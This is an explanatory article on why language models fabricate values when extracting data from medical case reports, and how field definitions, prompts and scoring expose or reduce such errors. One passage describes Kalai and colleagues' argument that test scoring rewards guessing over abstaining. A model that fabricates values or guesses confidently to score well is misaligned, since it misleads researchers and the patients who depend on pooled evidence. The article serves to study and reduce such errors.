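# Preventing fabricated values when language models extract medical information from case reports

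## Case reports, language models and fabricated values

A case report is a published account in which clinicians describe one patient or a few. To compare many such patients, researchers copy facts stated in the reports into a table, with a row for each patient and a column for each predefined item, such as age, drug dose or outcome. This process is called extraction. People long did it by hand, but they increasingly use large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing.

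Language models are fast and mostly accurate, but they sometimes enter a value where the case report has none. A fabricated value, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is an extracted value that the source text does not support. It looks like a genuine value in the finished table, so a reader can detect it only by checking the source.

### What a case report contains

In *Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman (2026), two editors of the journal *Clinical Case Reports*, expect a report to give the patient's history, the examination findings, a timeline, the tests and the diagnosis, the treatment with its dose and duration, and the outcome. A comparison with earlier published cases is a central part of the discussion that follows. A case report therefore mixes statements about its own patient with statements about other patients, often in the same vocabulary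 and a few paragraphs apart.

Many reports omit items on the editors' list. *Osteomyelitis of the jaws in patients with pycnodysostosis*, a review of a bone infection in people with a rare skeletal disease, scored 20 articles against the standard reporting checklist and found that none addressed prognosis. Even a patient's sex can be missing. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* used 4,917 patient records that curators had compiled by hand from case reports, and 1,500 of them leave sex unspecified. Some gaps are deliberate. Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman advise authors to omit or generalise personal details that might identify the patient. Other gaps come from habits of style, such as describing vital signs as "unremarkable", which leaves no number to extract.

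The following case report is invented. It is much shorter than a real one, but it has the same kinds of gap.

> **Invented case report.** A 61-year-old nulliparous patient taking haloperidol and lisinopril developed rigidity and tremor. The patient denied falls.
>
> **Discussion.** Haloperidol can cause parkinsonism. Published cases usually resolve once the patient stops the drug.

Haloperidol is an antipsychotic, lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and "nulliparous" means never having given birth. Parkinsonism is a group of signs, including stiffness and tremor, that resemble those of Parkinson's disease. Suppose a researcher wants seven fields from this text.

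| Field | What the text contains | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "61-year-old" | 61 |
| Sex | no direct statement, but "nulliparous" | female, if the researcher accepts what follows from the meaning of a word |
| Drugs | haloperidol and lisinopril | both |
| Dose | nothing | not reported |
| Tremor type | "tremor", without a type | not reported |
| Falls | "denied falls" | no |
| Outcome | nothing about this patient | not reported |

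The "No" for falls records the patient's answer to a question from the clinicians, whereas the "Not reported" for dose means that the text gives no dose. "Not reported" is an escape value, a permitted answer for when the text gives no value.

### Who extracts data from case reports

Rare diseases are the most obvious reason to extract information from case reports. Sarcomas, a varied group of cancers, affect about 5.6 people per 100,000 each year in Europe, and for an unusual sarcoma, reports of single patients may be most of the available evidence. Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to fill 53 fields for each of 24,588 abstracts of sarcoma case reports. Psychiatrists also have few trials to draw on for parkinsonism as a side effect of medication. Volkmer, Glück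 and colleagues (2025), in *Validating large language models against manual information extraction from case reports*, pooled data from 94 reports covering 127 patients, extracting it first by hand and then with GPT-4o.

Drug safety depends on single cases too. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The share has dropped to 35% since 2000, though that figure covers few products. Regulators also receive reports directly from doctors, patients and companies. In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe these submissions from inside the US Food and Drug Administration. Some fields arrive already filled in, but staff must read free text for the rest of the information.

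More recently, researchers have used case reports to build examinations for medical AI. *DiagnosisArena* (2025) collected 4,175 reports from ten journals. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) began with 98,994 open-access reports and used one model to rewrite the suitable ones as diagnostic puzzles. A second model flagged puzzles that were implausible or unfaithful to the source, which cut the collection from 19,428 to 14,489. Four physicians read 100 of the remaining puzzles and judged 98% free of hallucinated details. This is a good result, but it was measured after filtering had removed a quarter of the puzzles. It also concerns retelling a case, where a model can skip whatever the source leaves out, whereas a table has a cell for every field, even when the report gives no value for it.

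### What a fabricated value does to a small dataset

In a hypothetical review of 20 patients, the reports give outcomes for only eight, five of whom recovered. An accurate table would show recovery in five of eight patients (63%), with twelve outcomes unknown. If a model enters "recovered" for those twelve, the table will show recovery in 17 of 20 (85%) and no longer indicate that any outcomes are unknown.

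Collecting more reports would not fix this. Random errors partly cancel out as a dataset grows, but a model that fills gaps with the typical value errs in the same direction each time. In the invented case report, the typical outcome comes from the discussion, so a pooled table would seem to confirm a generalisation that the model had copied from there.

There is some direct evidence that findings from small datasets are fragile. In the data that Volkmer and colleagues extracted by hand, a patient's age was associated with the number of parkinsonian signs (p = 0.04). In the GPT-4o data, the association was no longer significant (p = 0.055 with every type of tremor counted separately), although the two versions agreed on about 89% of entries. A difference between medication groups in facial expression remained significant. The disagreements between the versions were of every kind, and fabrication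 may account for few of them. The association with age was never secure, because its p-value was so close to the conventional threshold of 0.05, but whether it was significant still depended on which extraction the researchers used.

Human extraction is too error-prone to serve as a gold standard. An investigation cited in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* found errors in 17% of 10,386 data items from 201 reviews of adverse events. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a statistician's check of 42 systematic reviews. Half contained errors, and the data-handling errors all changed summary results but did not overturn any conclusion. Those reviews pooled trials, however, so any wrong figure was combined with results from many patients. A dataset of 20 case reports has much less data to dilute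 an error.

### Why a model supplies a value that the text lacks

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt (the instructions and text that the user supplies) and the text generated so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the more probable, appends it and repeats the step. For the age field in the invented case report, the words "61-year-old" give 61 nearly all the probability. The report doesn't state a dose, so for that field the model relies on patterns from its training text, where the word haloperidol often appears near a figure in milligrams. This makes "5 mg" a likely continuation. "Not reported" is another, and its probability depends on the training and on the wording of the prompt. No step checks whether the chosen value came from the case report.

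Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation of such behaviour. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare generating statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They prove that a model's error rate when generating statements after initial training is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them, minus two corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort true ones from false ones unless they appeared in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%.

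Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while an abstention scores zero, so developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess.

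The theorem concerns facts that a model has to recall, whereas in extraction the case report is in the prompt, so the argument has little force for the age field. The dose field is closer to the birthday question, because nothing in the prompt determines the dose and any figure the model supplies is a guess.

Models may also have difficulty detecting gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect information missing from a text. They performed poorly, but did much better when a visible placeholder marked each gap. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, has difficulty representing something that is not there. The test is not an extraction task and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

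### Five kinds of error

*Fabrication*, in its plainest sense, means entering a value that has no basis in the text, such as "5 mg" in the dose field when the report gives no dose. The entry is fabricated even if 5 mg is an ordinary dose of haloperidol, while a misprinted dose that the model copied faithfully would be a correct extraction. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use "hallucination" more broadly, for any misleading medical content that a model generates. That definition suits a chatbot giving advice, but it is too broad for checking a table against its sources.

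In an *unsupported inference*, the model starts from a real clue but concludes more than the clue supports. Parkinsonism often causes a tremor at rest, so a model may enter "rest tremor" for the invented patient, whose clinicians wrote only "tremor". The text does not support this value either, but a clinician is more likely to accept it. In *CaseReportBench*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on reports of rare metabolic diseases and found that it added such inferences and merged separate details.

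There is disagreement about which inferences are acceptable, and the measured error rate depends heavily on the answer. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), one model wrote clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model checked them for hallucinations. The second model flagged 35% of the claims when it had to reject everything that nobody had said outright. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences, it flagged 9%, close to the 10% that human annotators found. The lenient rule makes sense for clinical notes, which are supposed to contain a doctor's interpretation, but it fits extraction badly because a researcher who counts tremor types needs to know what the clinicians observed. Inferring "female" from "nulliparous" is different, because it relies on the definition of the word and not on what such patients are usually like.

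*A true fact in the wrong field* is harder to catch, because a search of the source will find it. For example, a model might enter "rigidity" under tremor type. *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, which tested extraction from studies for meta-analysis, gives an example in which the model reported 32 members for a control group of 17. In the sarcoma abstracts, Reichenpfader and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in fields for place and time. The location of the primary tumour was right in 27 of 39 comparisons, while age at diagnosis was right in 73 of 74.

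The most likely error in the invented outcome field is *a fact from the discussion or from another patient*. A model could quote a sentence from the report as evidence for "resolved", but that sentence describes published cases in general. Reichenpfader and colleagues required a supporting quotation for every value and warn that a genuine quotation may still concern background information or a different tumour. The mistake can also happen when a report covers several patients. Volkmer and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4o and the human rater fell as the number of patients in a report rose, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

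An *omission* leaves out a fact that the source states, such as when lisinopril is missing from the drug list or the field for falls is blank even though the patient denied falling. The benchmark *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes omissions from hallucinations by comparing the output with reference answers, the values that human experts have agreed on. An error is an omission if the reference has a value but the output lacks the field, and a hallucination if the reference is empty but the output has a value.

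Counts of these errors vary with the texts and with what the checkers examined. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis studies. Missing or incorrect data made up 91% of the errors, and fabrication was uncommon. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, missing fields alone made up 88% of errors. The reviewers of the sarcoma abstracts never examined the fields the model left blank, so they had almost no way of finding omissions. Of 57 mismatches in a sample of 100 abstracts, 34 were values that the model had supplied where the reference was empty, and only one was an omission.

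The sarcoma sample shows how many opportunities for fabrication an extraction can contain. Of its 5,300 cells, 4,184 were empty in both the output and the reference. The reviewers found 34 unsupported values, which is less than 1% of the number of empty cells, but these were still the most common error they found.

### Three safeguards

Researchers commonly use three safeguards, often together. The first is a prompt that instructs the model to copy only what the text states and to answer "not reported" otherwise. The second is a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and the type of value each may hold. Software can enforce the schema during generation by blocking every token that would break it. The third is expert verification, in which a person with medical training compares the extracted values with the source. The protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study of prostate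 cancer imaging that also draws on patients' documents, combines a schema, a mandatory null (an explicitly empty value) for anything the documents do not mention, and instructions such as "do not infer a diagnosis from medication alone". In the invented case report, that instruction would stop a model from turning lisinopril into a history of high blood pressure. It would not stop the model from fabricating the dose "5 mg", which a schema would also accept in a dose field and an expert would catch only by looking for the dose in the text.

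## Choosing the fields and deciding how errors will be counted

When a case report doesn't give the value for a field, the model may fabricate one. Researchers therefore influence the number of fabricated values when they choose the fields, before they write any prompt.

*A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024) suggests which fields published case reports can fill. It compiles records of 6,668 patients with genetic diseases from 959 publications. Each record is a phenopacket, a standard format for one patient's clinical data. The records give the sex of 75.6% of patients. On average, they list 8.2 findings per patient as present and 11.8 as excluded, but only 4.3% of all findings have an age of onset. The corpus omits treatments and measurements, mainly because the publications rarely gave enough information about them.

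A field for the age at which each symptom began would thus be empty more than 95% of the time in this literature. Other literatures have different gaps. Reports of drug reactions, for example, are more likely to give a dose. The practical approach is to read a sample of the reports first, count how many give a value for each candidate field, and then decide whether to keep the field, make it less specific or drop it.

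### How much detail to ask for

In the parkinsonism study by Volkmer and colleagues, the fields required more detail than the case reports gave. The researchers took the fields from the motor section of the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale, which clinicians use while examining a patient to score the severity of signs such as rigidity, slowness and tremor. A search for psychiatric patients with drug-induced parkinsonism found 94 reports on 132 patients, and the researchers excluded five patients because the reports contained too little information about them. The reports on the remaining 127 did not give the severity of every sign, so instead of scoring severity, the researchers recorded each of the 18 motor items as 1 if the report mentioned the sign and 0 if it did not.

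One clinical rater filled in the items by hand under an expert's supervision. GPT-4o then did the same task, using a separate prompt for each item, based on the rating scale's instructions. The model and the rater agreed on 89.05% of all entries, including age and sex, and on 87.77% of the motor items. They agreed completely on 32 of the 94 reports, but in the report with the lowest agreement, they agreed on only 53% of entries. With only one rater to compare against, the study cannot show how many of the disagreements were the model's mistakes.

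The scale has four items for tremor: postural tremor of the hands (while the patient holds them out), kinetic tremor of the hands (during movement), the amplitude of rest tremor, and the constancy of rest tremor. Agreement on these was 60%, 81%, 32% and 35%, respectively. The researchers had already found it hard to separate the four items manually because the reports were not specific enough. When they merged the items into a single tremor item, agreement rose to 98%.

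Agreement was higher on the merged item because the reports contain the information needed to score it. The phrase "rigidity and tremor" in the invented report establishes that the patient had a tremor, but does not give its amplitude at rest. On the separate items, an unspecified tremor could be scored in more than one way. Two parties answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so agreement of 32% suggests that the rater and the model followed different conventions. Some of the improvement also comes from the merging itself, because if the rater enters a rest tremor and the model a postural one, they disagree about the type but agree that there was a tremor.

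Merging removes the distinction between a rest tremor and a tremor during movement, even for reports that specify it. A researcher who needs the distinction can keep two fields, one for whether the patient had a tremor and one for its type, and allow "not reported" as an answer in both.

Volkmer and colleagues also asked GPT-4o how confident it was in each answer. Keeping only the answers it rated 90% confident raised overall agreement with the rater from 89.05% to 90.12%, and lower thresholds brought no improvement. Such confidence ratings are of little use for finding the entries that need checking.

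### Which inferences to permit

If a case report describes a patient as "nulliparous" and the model enters "female", the researcher needs a written rule for whether that counts as an error. The choice of rule can change the results a great deal.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Texts with Generative Pre-trained Transformer Models*, ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 on passages from 60 case reports in anaesthesiology. They expected the models to infer sex from clues such as "he" or "prostate", but did not explain this in their original prompt. GPT-3.5 was right in 70% of the passages and GPT-4 in 95%. In every error, the model answered "none" despite a clue in the passage, rather than giving the wrong sex. After the researchers added definitions of each category to the prompt, GPT-4 corrected all three of its errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 17 of 18.

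Which model scored higher on body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) depended on how errors were counted. In 37 of the 60 passages, the index was missing but the height and weight were given, and Kim and colleagues counted it as an error if the model did not calculate the index. GPT-3.5 calculated it in 24 of the 37 and GPT-4 in only 11, so over all 60 passages GPT-3.5 scored 78% and GPT-4 scored 57%. If the researchers had wanted only values stated in the text, every blank in those 37 passages would have been correct and every calculation an error. The same output would then have scored 60% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4.

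A workable rule allows inferences that follow from arithmetic or from the meaning of a word, such as "nulliparous", but not those based on what is usual in similar patients. Under this rule, a diagnosis of breast cancer is not enough to record "female", even though nearly all patients with breast cancer are women. It also helps to record whether each value was explicit or inferred, so that users who want a stricter rule can remove the inferred ones.

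The definition should also specify what "sex" means. The phenopacket format, as *Phenopacket-tools* describes it, offers male, female, other and unknown for sex and has a separate optional field for gender. Strictly, "he" is evidence about gender and "prostate" is evidence about anatomy. Most case reports give no sign that the two differ, but a definition that accepts both kinds of evidence should specify which to use if they conflict.

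Some fields require interpretation. In *Delusion of Pregnancy*, a review of people with a fixed false belief that they are pregnant, Fabris and Ścigała (2026) recorded whether the delusion fulfilled a wish. They coded it that way if the report's authors gave it an equivalent label or if the narrative clearly met a written definition, and they published the definitions with their coding of each new case. Fields like this leave the most room for unsupported inference, so a model extracting them needs definitions at least as explicit as these.

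### Present, absent and not reported

The entry for falls in the invented report would change from "no" to "not reported" if the sentence "The patient denied falls" were removed. A field that allows only yes and no would show "no" in both cases, so nobody using the table could tell a patient who had not fallen from one whose clinicians never asked about falls.

Volkmer and colleagues scored unmentioned signs as 0, assuming that the patient did not have them, and list this among the study's limitations. A 0 may mean that the clinicians looked for the sign and did not find it, that they never looked, or that they found it and left it out of the report. The total number of signs, which the study related to age, therefore depends partly on how thoroughly clinicians examined each patient and wrote the report. The scoring also hides invented normal findings, because GPT-4o would enter 0 for one,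 just as it would for a sign the report never mentioned.

Counting unmentioned signs as absent can greatly change how common they appear. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Dutch models on general practitioners' notes for 2,000 patients with chest infections. Human annotators had labelled nine signs in the notes as present, absent or not reported. Confusion was present in 1.0% of the notes, explicitly absent in 2.1% and unmentioned in 96.9%. The share of patients with confusion is therefore 1% if the notes that don't mention it count as absent, and 31% if they are left out. The true figure probably lies between the two, since doctors are more likely to write about confusion when they suspect it. Crackles in the lungs, which doctors routinely listen for, are recorded as present or absent in 84%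 of the notes, so the choice matters much less for that field.

Published reviews of case reports also sometimes count missing information as "no". Fabris and Ścigała pooled 116 cases and coded a raised level of the hormone prolactin as "yes" in 24 and "no" in 92. They warn that the resulting 20.7% is only a lower bound, because many of the reports never mentioned a prolactin test. They could not correct the coding for 84 of the cases, which came from an earlier review that had published only totals. But they did include a "not specified" category for perceived foetal movement. They counted 53 patients who felt movement (46% of all patients, or 60% of those with information), 35 who did not and 28 whose reports did not specify. A researcher who records all three values can merge two of them later, but separating merged values means going back to the reports.

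Several formats and datasets already distinguish findings that a report doesn't mention from findings it says are absent. According to *GA4GH Phenopackets*, the phenopacket format can mark a finding as excluded, which differs from not listing it. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) enters "not mentioned" for any information missing from its 1,453 cases. Explicit absences are common enough to justify a separate value, with an average of 11.8 excluded findings per patient in the collection by Danis and colleagues.

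With three values, the researcher still has to choose a denominator. *Clinical overview and outcome of the Stuve-Wiedemann syndrome*, a review of a rare bone disease, codes features as present, absent or not reported, but by default divides by the whole cohort, which counts unreported features as absent. *Clinical, Biochemical, and Kidney Abnormalities in McKittrick–Wheelock Syndrome* divides by the number of cases with data. The safest practice is to print every proportion as a count over its own denominator. *The clinical spectrum of MECP2 variants in males*, a study of 22 patients' clinical records, does this.

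Falls need one more decision. *Visualizing the phenotype diversity*, which collected case reports of a rare neurological disorder called Alexander disease, found clinicians using "occasional fall" to describe unsteadiness. The definition has to separate the event from the sign. For the invented report, the two fields could look like this:

| | Sex | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | female, male, other, not reported | yes, no, not reported |
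| Accept | a direct statement, a pronoun, or a word or organ specific to one sex | a statement that this patient fell, did not fall or denied falling during the illness |
| Do not accept | the diagnosis, or how common the disease is in each sex | unsteadiness, a risk of falling, or falls in other patients |
| Entry for the invented report | female, inferred from "nulliparous" | no, from "denied falls" |

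### Building the reference answers

To count errors, a researcher needs reference answers for a sample of the reports. In systematic reviews, two people usually extract every value independently, using the same written definitions, then resolve disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Fabris and Ścigała used this method, as did the McKittrick–Wheelock review. The rate of agreement before discussion is worth publishing because it shows how far the definitions determine the answer. If two clinicians agree on tremor type in only 70% of reports, a model's score of 75% on that field means little.

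Annotating documents by hand is slow. Contextual AI spent 67.9 hours annotating 35 business and research documents for its benchmark *ExtractBench*, and did not report how well its three annotators agreed. An unrelated benchmark from LlamaIndex, also called *ExtractBench* (July 2026), covers 370 business documents and uses models to save labour. Several extraction systems fill in the same fields, and any value they all agree on, including null, becomes a candidate reference answer. When the systems disagree, reviewers decide whether more than one reading is defensible. If so, they rewrite the field's description, which they assume caused the disagreement, and run the systems again. If only one reading is defensible, a person checks the page and decides the value. If a field remains ambiguous, the reference can list several acceptable answers.

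Treating disagreement between models as a possible fault in the definition is useful for case reports too, but accepting whatever the models agree on is riskier. LlamaIndex chose systems from different families because related systems share mistakes, but even unrelated models may fill a gap with the same typical value. If they all enter "resolved" for the outcome of the invented patient, that fabricated value becomes the reference answer, and every model that produces it is marked correct. In a study of fabrication, people should decide which fields are empty without seeing any model's output.

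Human reference answers also contain mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported statements in summaries of news articles from two existing datasets. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original human labels did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. Measured against the revised labels, the models' accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. However, the reviewers read the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. They also agreed with each other only 83% to 88% of the time.

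Rechecking disagreements between the model and the reference answers is still sensible, but it introduces a bias. When a study tests a single model, every rechecked entry already counts as an error, so the revision can only raise the model's score. This process also misses mistakes that the model shares with the reference answers. A researcher can estimate how many there are by also rechecking a random sample of the entries where the two agree.

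### Scoring filled, null and missing fields

For each field, a model's output can contain a value, contain an explicit null, or omit the field. The two benchmarks called *ExtractBench* differ in how they handle these cases.

Contextual AI's version distinguishes all three and counts hallucinations and omissions separately. Separating null from missing helps diagnose errors, because a null suggests the model found nothing in the text, while a missing field may only mean the model skipped part of the task. Each field also has its own standard of correctness, such as an exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount of money, or a second model's judgement of whether two phrases mean the same thing.

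LlamaIndex's version scores a missing field as if it were null, and a null earns credit when the reference is also null. Apart from a few declared exceptions, values must match the reference exactly after some tidying of dates and spaces. The benchmark reports precision, normally the share of returned values that are correct, and recall, normally the share of reference values that the model recovered. But it counts every field that holds a single value in both calculations, even when the field is empty. A fabricated value, a wrong value and an omission therefore lower the score equally, and the final score does not show which of these errors a model tends to make. Only lists are scored differently. For example, if each drug has its own entry with a name and a dose, an extra drug lowers precision and a missing drug lowers recall.

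Marking a null as correct when the reference is also empty is fair to a cautious model, but it inflates the score when most fields are empty. In the sarcoma abstracts from Reichenpfader and colleagues' study, about 80% of the sampled cells were empty in the reference, so a program that returned nothing would have scored about 80%. Fabricated values therefore need a separate count, as in Contextual AI's scheme.

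### One set of errors, several rates

Even after researchers agree on what a fabricated value is, they can divide the number of fabrications by different totals. Suppose a small test has 100 fields, of which the reports state 60 and leave 40 unanswered. A model produces the following output:

| | Correct value | Wrong or fabricated value | Left empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the report | 55 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
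| Absent from the report | – | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The model fabricated four values in absent fields. That is 10% of the 40 absent fields, 6.5% of the 62 fields it filled, and 4% of all 100 fields. Its accuracy is 91%, counting 55 correct values and 36 correct blanks. All four percentages are correct, so an author could make the model look good by reporting only the 4% or the 91%.

The rate per absent field measures how often the model fabricates a value when the text has no answer, so it is the one to use when comparing prompts or models. The rate per filled field is the probability that a given value in the finished table has no basis in the text. This rate depends heavily on how many fields the reports leave unanswered. If the researcher adds 500 fields that none of the reports answer, and the model still fills 10% of absent fields, it will fabricate 54 values in 540 absent fields. The table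 will then contain 112 filled fields, 48% of them fabricated, although accuracy will fall only from 91% to 90%.

The three wrong values in stated fields should be counted separately from the four fabrications. One might be a misread age and another a fact about a different patient, and the text does not support either as an answer to the field. If both kinds count as errors, seven of the 62 filled values are wrong, or 11%. Omissions should also be counted, because a model can avoid all fabrication by leaving every field empty. This model omitted two of the 60 stated values, or 3.3%.

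All of these rates are uncertain when the sample is small. If a model fabricates values for 4 of 40 absent fields, the 95% confidence interval for its true fabrication rate is about 3% to 24%. The uncertainty is larger if errors cluster within reports, as they may when one report describes several patients.

A study of extraction should therefore publish five counts: correct values, wrong values, omissions, fabricated values in absent fields, and correct blanks. Readers can calculate the other rates from these. If the abstract has room for only two rates, they should be fabrications per absent field and omissions per stated field, each with its denominator. The study should also report the counts separately for each field, because a total can combine age, which nearly every report states, with dose, which many leave out. Readers also need the rule for inferences and the agreement between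 the human extractors. They cannot calculate a fabrication rate from the 89% in the parkinsonism study, because its coding did not record which signs the reports left unmentioned.

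## Writing the prompt and what its instructions achieve

After defining the fields, the researcher can write the prompt. It has to include those definitions and instructions for when a report gives no value or gives one that belongs to another person. Most extraction prompts draw on the same eight or so instructions. Each targets a particular kind of error, and nearly all can cause another kind.

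| Instruction | Error it targets | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use only facts stated in the text | fabrication | omission of facts that follow from the wording |
| Leave unknown fields empty, or enter "not reported" | fabrication | omission of values that are hard to find |
| Do not infer | unsupported inference | omission of inferences that the researcher wanted |
| Quote the supporting words | fabrication and unsupported inference | omission of values that no single passage states in full |
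| Ignore the discussion | facts about published cases | omission of facts about this patient that appear only there |
| Keep patients apart | values from another patient in the same report | extra work to identify each patient |
| Follow the worked examples | omission, wrong format or wrong level of detail | values copied from the examples |
| Extract one category at a time | omission from long lists of fields | more requests, and the same fact under two categories |

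These instructions can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. A flat ban on inference contradicts a definition that accepts "nulliparous" as evidence of a patient's sex, and the researcher cannot predict which one a model will follow. It is better to name the forbidden inferences, such as inferring a diagnosis from medication alone. An instruction to use only stated facts also needs an escape value for the model to enter when the text states nothing.

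### A prompt for the outcome field

The shortest prompt for the outcome field of the invented report would be "What was the outcome?" This question presupposes an answer, so a model is likely to take "resolved" from the sentence about published cases in the discussion.

Adding "use only stated facts, otherwise enter 'not reported'" might not help, because the text does state that cases resolve, and the prompt still has no rule about whose outcome counts. Telling the model to ignore the discussion would be enough for this report, but the discussion in real reports sometimes returns to the patient, perhaps to mention that she was well six months later, and the model would miss that. A rule that only the patient's own outcome counts is therefore safer.

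The prompt should also list the permitted answers and rule out the most likely unsupported inference, that a patient recovered because the doctors stopped the drug. Asking for the supporting sentence lets a reader check the answer. At least one worked example should have no answer, since a model given only filled examples may fill the field every time. If the examples concern a different disease, a value copied from them will be easy to spot.

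> Extract the outcome of the parkinsonism in the patient this report describes. Choose one: resolved, improved, unchanged, worse, not reported. You may use any section, including the discussion, but only sentences about this patient. Disregard other patients, published cases and statements about what usually happens. Do not infer the outcome from the diagnosis, the treatment or the absence of later complaints. Copy the sentence that supports your answer. If there is none, enter "not reported" and leave the quotation empty. For example, if a report says "Her rash cleared a week after she stopped amoxicillin," enter "resolved" and quote the whole sentence. If it says "She developed a rash on amoxicillin. Such rashes usually clear within days," enter "not reported" and leave the quotation empty.

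The correct reply for the invented report is "not reported" with an empty quotation. A model that still answers "resolved" will probably quote the sentence about published cases, and anyone who reads the quotation can see the mistake. For a report on several patients, the researcher can run the prompt once per patient and identify the patient in the first line, such as "patient 2, the 34-year-old man".

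### A source-only prompt for 24 case reports

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, used a similarly cautious prompt for whole case reports. GPT-4.1 extracted the history, examination, test results, image findings and diagnosis from 24 reports in internal medicine. The prompt limited the model to information that the report stated explicitly, required it to leave every other field empty, and instructed it not to "infer, speculate, normalize, or generate new medical content". The model had to describe images using only the captions and the article, without interpreting the images themselves, and give the diagnosis as the article reported it, without rewriting.

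The researchers extracted the values to build diagnostic dialogues, in which a model under test receives the history first, then the images and finally the decisive test results. GPT-4.1 wrote a reference version of each dialogue from the extracted values, and GPT-5.1 then compared the content of the dialogues with those values. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.99 for the final diagnosis, 0.69 for the diagnostic reasoning and 0.67 for the image findings. The two lower scores were mostly due to items in the dialogues that had no counterpart among the extracted values.

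These scores cover only the step from the extracted values to the dialogue, whereas the source-only prompt governs the earlier step from the article to the extracted values. If GPT-4.1 had fabricated a laboratory result during extraction and then repeated it in the dialogue, GPT-5.1 would have counted a match. Wang and colleagues did not compare the extracted fields with the articles, try a second prompt, or have clinicians formally score the results, and they acknowledge that their references are not independent expert annotations. The prompt's wording is a good template, but the study does not measure how many fabricated values it prevents.

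As a side effect, literal extraction can record an image's labels as findings. In one mismatch, the findings extracted for an electrocardiogram included the coloured markers that labelled parts of the trace, along with the heart rhythm.

### CaseReportBench

CaseReportBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests several prompts on case reports by comparing the models' answers with experts' reference answers. It contains 138 open-access reports, mainly on inborn errors of metabolism, which are genetic disorders of the body's chemistry. Two specialists marked the passages relevant to 14 categories, including history, neurology, the lymphatic system, and laboratory and imaging results.

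The researchers tested GPT-4o and four smaller open models in three main arrangements. The first used a separate prompt for each category and ran it on the whole report. The second ran the same prompts only on sections with a matching subheading, so the history prompt, for instance, wasn't run on a section headed "Laboratory Findings". The third used a single global prompt for all 14 categories. Each arrangement had one version with instructions only and another with two worked examples per category, plus an example of an empty output for text with no relevant information.

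The study reports the following "hallucination" rates. The ranges in the category columns cover the whole-report and matching-section arrangements, and the range in the last column covers the versions with and without examples.

| Model | Category prompts, no examples | Category prompts, with examples | Global prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.1–44.2% | 38.6% | 88.2–92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.0–55.4% | 53.9–54.3% | 92.9% |
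| Llama 3 8B | 61.1–61.2% | 53.0–53.2% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.7% | 57.3–57.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9–85.2% | 84.9–85.2% | 92.9% |

Restricting the text by subheading made almost no difference to the fabrication rate, probably because most reports had too few subheadings for the filter to matter. Adding "think step by step" made no difference, though the researchers tested it only on Qwen2.5 32B. Worked examples lowered the rate for all four open models, most clearly for the three smaller ones, but did not change it for GPT-4o.

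These percentages include more than fabricated values, because Zhang and colleagues counted as a hallucination any extracted information that was absent from the experts' annotations. A true detail that the experts left out therefore counts as a hallucination, and so may a correct finding that is put in a neighbouring category or worded differently. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's poor result partly to strict metrics that penalise synonyms. Examples may have lowered the rate by showing the open models how long and how literal an entry should be. The fall from 44% to 39% for Qwen2.5 7B could therefore have happened without any change in the number of fabricated values.

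The two specialists' own disagreements suggest how much such a measure overcounts, because one specialist's work, scored against the other's by the same rule, would also have shown a considerable "hallucination" rate. Before they reconciled their annotations, their entries matched exactly in 49% of cases, and word overlap averaged 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They had to revisit 422 entries with very low overlap. Their entries matched exactly in fewer than 1% of reports for history and fewer than 4% for laboratory and imaging results. Agreement on the lymphatic system was nearly perfect, but only two of the 138 reports have any lymphatic annotation, so the specialists were mostly agreeing that there was nothing to mark.

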